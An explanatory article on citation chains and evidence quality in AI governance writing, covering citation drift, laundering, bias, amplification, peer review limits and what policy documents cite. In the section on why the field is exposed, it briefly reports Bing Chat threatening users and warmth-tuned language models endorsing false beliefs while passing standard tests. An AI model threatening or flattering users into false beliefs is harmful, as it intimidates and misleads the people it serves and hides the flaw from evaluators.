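# Citation Chains and Evidence Quality in the AI Governance Literature

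## What is a citation chain, and who writes the AI governance literature?

AI governance is the laws, standards, company rules and institutions through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Writing on it depends on factual claims about how capable AI systems are, how many people use them and what harm they do, and most writers take those claims from other documents. A citation chain is the series of documents through which a claim passes from its primary source to the text a reader sees. The primary source is the document that first reports the data, measurement, survey or event behind the claim. A secondary source repeats or summarises an earlier claim.

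In an invented example, a company that sells recruitment software surveys 120 managers at software firms, and 48 of them, or 40%, say they expect to try AI for sorting job applications within two years. The company publishes a short report with the questionnaire and the count. A blogger repeats the finding but leaves out that only 120 people answered. An analyst at a think tank cites the blog post but leaves out that the managers worked at software firms. Then an official at a labour ministry, shortening a paragraph for a white paper, quotes the think tank's figure as the share of managers who use AI to sort applications.

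Successive writers dropped the sample size, then the industry, then the difference between expecting to do something and doing it. Each change looks small compared with the previous document, but the ministry's sentence has little in common with the survey. This is citation drift, a change in a claim's scope, certainty or subject as writers pass it on. The example also shows citation laundering, in which a weak claim gains authority because more reputable documents cite it. Readers who would have dismissed a vendor's poll of 120 people now see its result in a white paper. The term does not imply intent, and nobody in the example set out to mislead.

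The ministry's claim may still be true. Perhaps 40% of managers use such tools, or perhaps 60% do, but the survey is not enough to determine the share. A broken citation chain means that a claim is poorly supported, but not that it is false.

### Five ways a chain fails

The root source is the earliest document a reader can reach by following a citation chain backwards. It may not be the primary source. For example, if a blog post cites a recruitment company's report and the company has since taken the report offline, the blog post is the root source, even though it contains no data.

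1. The root source has no evidence. The blogger gives the 40% figure without a link, or the link leads to a page with the same bare figure. There may well have been a survey, but nobody can inspect it.
2. The claim drifts. The evidence exists, and it supports something narrower or more tentative than the final text.
3. Many citations share one root. A newspaper, a bank and the ministry all print the 40% figure with different footnotes, and every footnote leads back to the same 120 managers. A reader who counts documents sees three confirmations of what is one survey.
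4. A journal has retracted the source. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The authors or host of a preprint, working paper or report can also remove it, often with little explanation, which is a withdrawal. Either can come years after the ministry has printed its white paper, and the footnote stays as it was.
5. The source does not exist. An invented reference is a citation to a non-existent work, whatever produced it. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from a Stanford security research centre, names three official bodies whose documents relied partly on such references between May 2025 and April 2026.

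Two checks catch some of these problems. An existence check tests whether a cited work is real and whether the citation describes it correctly, so it exposes invented references and little else. A support check tests whether the cited work supports the citing text. A support check on the ministry's footnote would catch the change from "expect to try" to "use", because the think tank's report still has the earlier wording. It would miss the loss of the industry and the sample size, which were dropped earlier in the chain. A reader can find a shared root only by tracing and comparing several chains, and a retraction only by looking up the source's current status.

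### Who writes, and what review their texts receive

AI companies, universities, think tanks, consultancies, governments, international bodies and people posting on internet forums all write about AI governance. Much of their work is grey literature, meaning reports that governments, think tanks, companies and consultancies publish outside journals and academic conferences. Some of it also counts as policy documents, meaning texts in which a government, international body or think tank informs or states policy. Academic papers about policy do not count.

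The mix of authors is visible in US rulemaking, where agencies must invite public comment on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but at equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Businesses mostly cited websites. Over half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them, including civil society groups, universities, businesses and trade associations, accounted for 55% of self-citations. The method detects self-citations to research papers better than those to websites, so it probably undercounts self-citation by companies that cite their own blogs. In this field,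 an organisation pressing a claim is commonly also the primary source for it.

University researchers send their work to journals and conferences. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* describes the typical journal process. An editor checks a manuscript's fit and format, then invites reviewers, who assess it independently and recommend for or against publication. The editor then decides, often after one or more rounds of revision. In AI, conferences matter as much as journals, and the leading one, NeurIPS, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025).

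Many of the same researchers first post a preprint, a research paper made public before, or without, formal peer review. Moderators at arXiv, the largest server for AI preprints, quickly check whether a submission is in the right subject area and is likely to interest professional researchers, according to its page *Volunteer Moderators*. A moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and the paper goes up. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, states in its *Moderation Policy* that it does no peer review, and it aims to post papers within three days. arXiv has become stricter about review articles and position papers in computer science. The technology news site The Decoder reported that arXiv now relies on outside peer review to filter these papers because language models had made them easy to mass-produce. This affects AI governance directly, since much of its academic writing consists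 of surveys and arguments for a position.

AI companies publish blog posts, safety policies and technical reports on their models, and they decide what goes in and who sees a draft. They also write a large share of the academic literature. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023. University bylines can also omit industry ties. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy left out the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. A later note conceded that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

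Think tanks review their own work, some of them carefully. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022. RAND's reviewers apply them at a project's start and midway, and again to the finished product. RAND also requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, according to its *Research Integrity* page. These are RAND's own commitments, and other think tanks can publish without them. Consultancies publish surveys and forecasts under their own names, usually with no outside review that a reader could examine.

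Government publications vary in how they are reviewed. In the United States, a White House budget office bulletin (Federal Register, 2005) requires agencies to obtain peer review of "influential" scientific information before releasing it, but leaves the form of review largely to the agency. The bulletin does not directly cover studies by consultants, companies or universities, but it applies if an agency plans to release such a study as its own official information and the effect on policy would be substantial. If the labour ministry's 40% were a US agency's figure, it might therefore have needed a review that the original survey never had. The bulletin also distinguishes peer review from public comment, because the people who know a subject best may never submit a comment.

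The *International AI Safety Report*, which began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit, is the most heavily reviewed text from an international body. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then read the consolidated draft, and the writers decide the final text. Posts on forums such as LessWrong are at the other extreme, since any expert criticism comes from commenters after publication.

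Reviewing a document does not mean reviewing the works it cites. This matters most for texts that are far removed from any data. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) reviews existing reviews, and its first author screened the literature alone, in two digital libraries, to save time. Anyone who cites it for an empirical finding is at least two documents away from the original study. Bengio and colleagues address part of the problem by putting an asterisk in their bibliography beside every work that an AI company published or whose authors are mostly company-affiliated.

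### Why AI governance is exposed

AI research moves faster than journal publishing. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities that improve from month to month while major laws take years to draft and pass. Between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions of their report, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from those taking a programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. A journal that spends a year on a paper ends up publishing measurements of systems that developers have since replaced, so writers turn to preprints, which made up about two-fifths of the research articles cited in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied. Long citation chains add further delay. A figure that takes eighteen months to pass through three documents can be out of date even if every writer copied it accurately.

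Companies also hold much of the evidence. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results, sometimes for defensible reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper and colleagues give the case of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the system and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Someone tracing a claim about the cause would soon run out of documents. More often, the trace ends at something the company published, with no outside measurement to compare it with.

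Few policy staff can make up for this by testing a technical claim themselves. Bengio and colleagues make the more cautious claim that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. The skill matters because the most widely repeated numbers are often hard to interpret. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs. The models still scored about as well as before on standard tests, so an official who saw only those scores would have missed the problem.

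Public health officials can use GRADE, an agreed scheme for grading evidence. AI policy has nothing as mature. Bommasani also found no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy, though that survey predates the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. Without a mature grading scheme, hurried readers tend to judge a source by its publisher or by whether it has passed peer review.

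### What peer review checks

According to the bulletin in the Federal Register, reviewers typically weigh whether a study's hypotheses are clear, its design is valid, its data collection is sound, its methods suit the question, and its conclusions follow. A competent reviewer applying these criteria to the recruitment survey would have objected to any claim about managers in general. But the criteria don't require a reviewer to open the works a paper cites or rerun its analysis.

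Reviewers usually cannot rerun a paper's analysis. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary in epidemiology, points out that they seldom have the data or the code, or the time to go through them. Its example is a misprint of 1.07 as 1.70, which hardly matters in a test statistic. In an estimate of relative risk, the same misprint turns a 7% increase into a 70% one, and a later policy analysis may pick up that number from among the dozens in the paper.

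Reviewers have performed poorly in experiments. In one, researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted, planted nine major errors in each and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a secondary source for the experiment. A 2003 review from the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence, found little evidence that peer review ensures quality in biomedical research. *Peer Review*, the 2012 overview that reports this finding, adds that reviewers are poor at spotting fraud; *Science*, for example, published two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk. However, *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences* describes a study in the *Lancet* in which 400 readers, who did not know which version they had, rated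 manuscripts significantly higher after review and editing. Peer review may therefore improve papers without ensuring their quality. All of this evidence comes from medicine, and how far it applies to AI conferences is uncertain, though 25,000 submissions a year give little reason to expect closer reading.

A preprint may be identical to the paper a journal publishes a year later. Editors also reject papers for lack of novelty or poor fit with the journal, and neither reason bears on whether the findings are correct. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, 401 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the others were probably too recent to have done so.

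Writers on AI governance differ in how they treat sources that have not been peer reviewed. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) excluded 33 such papers and reports on grounds of academic rigour. That rule is easy to apply, but it shuts out most company and think-tank reports, whatever their quality, and evidence in this field often appears there first. The first *International AI Safety Report* had no such rule, and Bommasani notes that its expert writers chose sources for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. This approach keeps that evidence but relies heavily on the writers' judgement. The US bulletin warns against trusting a paper just because a journal published it. Journals differ widely in how rigorously they review, and if an agency finds that a journal's reviewers never asked how uncertain a result was, it can order its own review.

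## How does a weak claim gain authority as it is repeated?

Peer reviewers seldom open the works a paper cites, so a weak claim can pass through dozens of reviewed papers unchecked. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one such claim, about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, through an entire medical literature. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established.

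Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 242 papers that discussed whether β amyloid and two related molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He collected every statement on the question and the 675 citations offered in support, and marked which papers contained their own data. A colleague checked 17% of the papers. Greenberg mapped who cited whom and found three distortions, which he called bias, amplification and invention.

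### Bias, amplification and invention

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers with experimental data supported the amyloid claim, but all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of those came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. They found five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 later citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so the bias seems to have been against the findings and not the researchers.

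Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to the next. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 40 paths from the ten papers to the experiments. An eleventh paper that cites the review adds one citation and four more paths to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in Greenberg's network rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view.

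The number of citation paths rises steeply in any literature that relies on reviews, whether or not its claims are sound, so the concentration of paths is more informative than the total. One review with no data of its own lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%, compared with about 8% for four papers picked at random.

Greenberg uses "invention" to describe citations that create facts the cited works do not contain. One study found none of the relevant protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Other citations presented a hypothesis as fact. Researchers had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them for the statement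 that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained bias or invention.

He did not test whether the amyloid claim is true. He studied only one belief, so his work cannot show how common the pattern is, but researchers have found citation bias elsewhere. *Citation bias*, an article by the James Lind Library, describes a 1992 analysis of trials of cholesterol-lowering treatment, in which supportive trials received almost six times as many citations as unsupportive ones. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that, in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that found harm to human health were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than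 negative ones.

### The opioid letter

In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of a drug surveillance programme at Boston University, published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite wide use of narcotics in hospitals. They did not report how they had identified addiction or whether anyone had followed up with the patients after they went home.

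Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 later citations of the letter, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters the journal printed at about the same time. Two reviewers independently assessed each citation. In 439 cases (72%) the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 491 (81%) they did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The omission mattered because doctors had begun prescribing opioids for chronic pain, to people who took them at home for long periods. Citations rose sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in 1995. CBS News quoted one citing author who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

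Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis. Their count establishes what authors wrote, but not how much it changed what doctors prescribed. The letter is still misreported, even in articles about its influence. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* says two patients became dependent, but Porter and Jick reported four. Their letter does mention two patients, but only as the number whose addiction involved the drug meperidine.

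Opioid research also has an example of a claim that spread without being tested empirically. "Pseudoaddiction", a term coined in 1989, is the idea that patients who seem addicted may simply need better pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed it by 2014. Eighteen added to the idea or questioned it on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, but none of the 224 tested it empirically.

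### How often citations misstate their sources

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources, and found that 16.9% were wrong. A quotation here is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it repeats the exact words. Major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. A typical minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into 42 patients. The error rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s, and it is only slightly lower in prestigious journals. The rate varied widely between studies, so the average is a rough guide.

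Readers will also find a higher error rate of 25.4%, which comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Some of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often quote the same reference more than once. When Jergas and Baethge corrected for this, the studies in their 2015 review gave 17.0%, so the later, lower figure does not mean that authors became more careful. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%. Outside medicine there is less evidence. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1% it was open to other interpretations.

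Modest error rates compound along a citation chain. Suppose each writer who repeats a claim has a 0.9 probability of keeping its scope, meaning the people and conditions it applies to. The probability that the scope survives five retellings is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so about four chains in ten end with a claim broader than the evidence. The 0.9 is only an illustration, but the measured error rates give similar results. If each retelling carries the 8.0% risk of a major error, 66% of claims survive five retellings without one. At 16.9%, the rate for errors of any kind, 40% survive.

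This calculation assumes that writers err independently and that nobody goes back to the primary source to restore what was lost. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) gives reason to doubt the first assumption. It used software to compare 13 million pairs of sentences from citing papers and the papers they cited, and found a "telephone effect". When one paper conveyed a finding poorly, later papers that cited both it and the original were even less faithful. A writer who cites the original may therefore not have relied on it.

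### Counting one study five times

Repetition can inflate confidence in a claim even when every writer quotes it correctly. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A study then reports a result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). Multiplying the odds by 3 makes them 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

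Now suppose that a newspaper, a bank, a think tank, a consultancy and a ministry each report that study. The evidence has not changed, so a reader should still be 43% sure of the claim. A reader who treats the five reports as five separate studies multiplies the odds by 3 five times. The odds become 243 to 4, and the reader is 98% sure of the claim.

In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that when several sources agreed, participants were equally confident whether the agreement came from independent primary sources or could be traced to only one. This happened even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. In later experiments, however, reported in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, participants gave more weight to independent sources once the researchers made clear that those sources had used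 different data and methods, information that footnotes rarely provide.

Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem independent but share one origin. In its purest form, the original source ends up citing a source that relied on it, as when a blogger guesses at a figure, a newspaper prints it, and the blogger then cites the newspaper.

A related term, the Woozle effect, describes a claim that gains credibility because people frequently cite a source that does not adequately support it. Beverly Houghton coined the name at a criminology conference in 1979. It comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet walk in circles following what they think are a Woozle's tracks, and grow alarmed as their own footprints multiply. In 1980, the sociologist Richard Gelles used the term to describe how others had cited his own small study of family violence. A second researcher cited the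 data without the qualifications, and others then cited both works, which made one limited finding look like two general ones.

### When contrary results stay unpublished

Even independent studies can mislead if readers see only some of them. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how a community comes to treat a claim as fact. In the model, researchers test the claim repeatedly, and each positive or negative result may be wrong. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers start with some degree of belief and revise it after each paper by the same arithmetic as in the 43% example, unaware that results are missing. The process ends when belief is high enough for the community to accept the claim or low enough to reject it.

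In the model, a false claim tends to gain acceptance if journals publish too small a share of negative results. If tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time, a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 (60% against 5%), while a negative result multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% against 95%). It therefore takes nearly three negatives to cancel one positive. In 1,000 tests of a false claim, researchers would get about 50 positives and 950 negatives. If journals publish all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, readers see fewer than two negatives for each positive and belief in the claim tends to rise, whereas if journals publish a fifth of the negatives, readers see nearly four for each positive and belief tends to fall. Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and a demanding standard for acceptance,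 a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

Real publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative, and another 5 as if they were positive.

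Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not help if published results favor the wrong conclusion on average, because more of them will tend to strengthen the false belief. The problem is worse if researchers try several analyses and report the one that works, because false positives are then more common than readers assume. In the model, making negative results easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance helped a great deal. But Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, argue that affirmative citation bias also works against criticism of entrenched claims, so publishing a refutation may not be enough.

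True claims nearly always became accepted in the model, so a claim's acceptance is not a reason to think it false. Nissen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to minor facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. They exclude the link between smoking and cancer, for example, because it rests on a vast body of research that well-funded opponents had strong reasons to attack.

### Honest error and reasonable trust

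Most of these mechanisms can operate without bad faith. Baethge and Jergas, drawing on their own experience as authors and editors, attribute many quotation errors to time pressure or simple misreading. Greenberg suggests that many authors in his network may not have known about the contrary data, since no review article mentioned them. He also describes the network as a possible information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to follow the prevailing view rather than what they know privately. Repeating an accepted claim makes a paper easier to publish and a grant easier to win, but each person who joins a cascade makes it harder for others to discover that the claim is unsound. Publication bias can also arise without bad faith, when researchers do not bother to write up dull results.

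Invention is harder to excuse, and Greenberg attributes it to either intent or scholarly negligence. A citation network cannot distinguish the two, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Some exists for opioids. In 2007, the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about addiction. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* draws on an archive of industry documents and identifies 15 scientific articles mentioned in 3,666 documents that supported five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive. The paper concludes that the citations made the claims more credible and obscured conflicts of interest, but companies can exploit careless citation without having caused it.

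Repeated citation is often sensible because writers cannot re-examine everything they rely on. Greenberg accepts that many beliefs that spread through expert trust rest on sound data. How much a repetition should count depends on whether the people repeating the claim would have noticed if it were wrong. In the 43% example, a statistician who checked the study's raw data and found no errors would give the reader good reason to go somewhat above 43%, but a newspaper that reprinted the press release would not. A panel of specialists that has weighed all the studies on a question deserves more trust than any single study, and a writer can reasonably cite the panel for its overall judgement.

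Citing the panel's report for a number that somebody else measured is different. Greenberg makes the same distinction, holding that reviews amplify a claim only when authors cite them for experimental results reported elsewhere. Many researchers count such second-hand quotations as errors in themselves. They made up 5.3% of quotations in the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled.

### From medicine to AI policy

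The arithmetic applies to any subject. The experiments on consensus also apply fairly well to AI governance, because they did not depend on medical knowledge. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, for instance, 78 American adults judged 60 varied real-world claims in a mock social media feed, and almost all of them moved towards the consensus. Officials and analysts may be more sceptical than these participants, but the experiments did not include them.

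The measured rates do not transfer to AI governance, where much of the writing is grey literature. Baethge and Jergas warn that the studies they pooled rarely examined such literature. The error rate might be lower than 16.9% for a think tank with careful fact-checkers and far higher for a hurried consultation response.

Greenberg's method is also harder to apply to claims about AI. He could search one index for nearly every English-language paper on his question, and he had ten papers with data to compare. Claims about AI pass through web pages and reports that no single index covers. Many popular figures each come from a single survey that nobody has repeated. Citation bias can't occur in those cases because there is no contrary study to ignore, but amplification and invention still can.

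The Nissen model fits AI least well where it assumes that researchers keep testing the same claim. Developers replace an AI system before a dozen groups have tested it, so a claim about "AI" can persist as people apply it to newer systems that nobody has yet examined.

AI companies also publish selectively, since they choose which internal test results to release and have a commercial reason to hold back embarrassing ones. Researchers who look for dangerous capabilities have the opposite incentive, because finding one makes a more interesting paper than finding none. These two incentives do not necessarily cancel out.

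## What do documents on AI policy cite?

Overton, a subscription database, is the nearest thing to a complete index of policy documents. It collects them from the web and lists the research and other policy documents that each one cites. Many of the large counts of what policymakers cite use Overton's data, so they have the same gaps.

### How Overton matches policy texts to research

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Overton finds references in policy documents. Overton collects documents written by policymakers or mainly for them. Software searches the full text of each document for strings that look like references and picks out the title, source and year. It then looks for a match in Crossref, a registry of research publications, and records the matching work's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals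 give their papers. To find references to other policy documents, the software compares the same strings with the documents already in Overton.

If the labour ministry's white paper had cited a journal article for its 40% figure in a conventional footnote, Overton would probably have recorded the citation. It would also have recorded a footnote to the think tank's report, provided that it had already indexed the report. But its record of the chain would usually stop there, because the blog post and the recruitment company's survey are neither research publications nor policy documents. If the white paper had said only "a recent survey found", with no footnote, Overton would not have recorded the source.

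Overton's developers would rather miss a reference than record a false one, so its counts tend to be too low. The matching works best on Western reference styles and often fails for works without a DOI or in languages such as Chinese and Japanese. Most of the documents date from 2009 or later, two-thirds are in English, and 40% come from the United States. Japan supplies more documents than almost any other country, yet Overton finds few references in them. Murat and colleagues suspect this is partly because they cite local literature that the software cannot match.

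Even a correct match shows only that the cited work exists and that the document mentions it, because matching does not involve checking the document's claim against the source.

### How many policy documents cite research

Murat and colleagues analysed all 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. They found that 7.7% cited at least one scholarly work and 10.6% cited at least one other policy document. The rate depends heavily on who published the document.

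| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of these that cite scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other (repositories and non-governmental organisations) | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Government documents make up so much of the total that they mostly determine the overall rate. Murat and colleagues offer two explanations for the low government figure of 4.7%. Officials may make little use of research or consult it without citing it, or the software may miss what they cite, especially when local governments use local sources. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, so the figure should not be read as the share of government documents that use research. Documents on health and the economy also cite scholarship far more often than documents on law and politics. AI policy spans all of these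 subjects, so little can be inferred about it from the overall rates.

The share of documents that cite scholarship depends heavily on the denominator. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, also used Overton, but kept only the roughly 1.2 million government documents with at least one recorded reference. Of these, 52% cited only policy sources, 24% only scholarly ones and 24% both. The share citing scholarship is 48% on this count, compared with 4.7% on the other. Both figures are correct, but quoting either without its denominator starts a misleading citation chain.

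Whether citing scholarship has become more or less common depends on which documents a researcher includes. In the full Overton database, recent documents are less likely than older ones to cite scholarship, perhaps because Overton has added many government documents that cite none. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) covers only US congressional committees and ideological think tanks, and estimates that the share of their documents citing science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

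Many governments also rely on documents from abroad. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger found that only 13.2% of the policy references in African government documents were to national sources, compared with 73% in a group made up mainly of Western European countries. A foreign report may be the best evidence available, but its figures describe other people and institutions, so a writer who applies them to another country without saying so changes their scope.

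### Research in AI policy documents

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy specifically. The number of AI policy documents grew substantially from 2018, with the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations publishing the most. These documents mainly cited research from journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and *Nature* and *Science* were prominent. The United States was the main producer and funder of this research, but other rich countries and China were also important.

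This pattern is a little surprising because so much work in the field first appears as preprints and conference papers. Policymakers may prefer famous journals or find them easier to defend as sources. But Overton is also more likely to match works that have a DOI and a tidy reference, which would make journals look more dominant than they are.

AI policy documents also connect to research indirectly, through other policy documents. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?*, examined 9,963 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links from them to research articles. About 94% of the links were indirect, meaning that the document cited another policy document that had cited the article. Documents from the European Union and intergovernmental organisations tended to reach research indirectly and by several routes at once, while national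 governments such as Spain and Singapore more often cited articles directly. Reports by intergovernmental organisations were also common intermediaries between governments and studies.

The 94% figure needs the same caution as Greenberg's citation paths. If a ministry cites one report from an international body, and the report cites 200 articles, that single footnote creates 200 indirect pathways, even if the ministry used only one number from the report, or none. A high share of indirect pathways therefore partly reflects the length of the reports' reference lists, and does not mean that officials took 94% of their evidence second-hand. It does show how many studies are one document away from the text that a minister reads.

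A connection between research and policy means even less when it runs through more steps. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) traces links between research papers and the documents of intergovernmental organisations. Within three steps, 71.2% of information science papers and 37.0% of physics papers connect to at least one citation by such an organisation. On this basis, a university could truthfully describe most of an information science department's work as "connected to policy" even if no official had read any of it.

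### Two parties, two literatures

Policymakers who cite research may see only part of it. Furnas and colleagues compared the papers cited by Republicans and Democrats, using 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological position. They assigned each committee document to the party that controlled the committee. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

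Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both parties, partly because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each. Randomly shuffling the citations, while keeping the totals for each party and each paper, showed that 12 to 13% of papers would have been cited by both if party made no difference. Among papers that Congress had cited at least twice, the observed share was 31.1%, against 58.7% expected.

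The gap between the parties' citations remained when Furnas and colleagues paired documents with nearly identical titles, so differences in subject don't fully explain it. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited work on how the gains are distributed, while a right-leaning one cited work almost entirely on jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. Every citation in either document could support the claim it is attached to, and someone who read only that document would still miss much of the evidence.

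This data is not specific to AI and stops in 2021. The nearest evidence is a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), which breaks the result down by field. The share of papers cited by both sides was roughly half what chance would produce in economics, energy and pharmacology, but only 20 to 25% in computer science. This may have changed, since AI has become far more prominent in Congress since 2021.

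### What commenters send to US regulators

Much of the evidence enters the policy process through public comments, though these are not policy documents. Tran and colleagues searched for federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a proposal, and kept the 40 that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response. They gathered 13,698 comments, including some obtained through a freedom of information request. They then dropped 10,452 comments under two pages, mostly from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns. The remaining 2,664 are therefore the longer and more professional submissions, not a sample of public opinion.

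Software and language models, which made some mistakes, extracted the citations and sorted 26,540 of them by type. About 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to laws and cases. About 3,500 of the websites were news articles, but the largest group of websites, more than a third of all citations, was a mixed category that could include anything from a technical report to a company blog. It is therefore unclear whether much of the evidence before regulators comes from primary sources, secondary sources or advertisements.

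Commenters differed in both the kind and the amount of evidence they cited. Controlling for comment length, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and government bodies cited government sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Civil society groups cited every kind of source at two to three times the business rate. Individuals cited the least.

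Trade associations represent many of the same companies, but they cited laws at 3.3 times the business rate and government sources at 2.3 times. They cited research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms write informally from experience and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. They read the overall pattern as evidence that businesses don't overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in comments. The data don't cover lobbying, testimony or the press, through which businesses can also influence policy.

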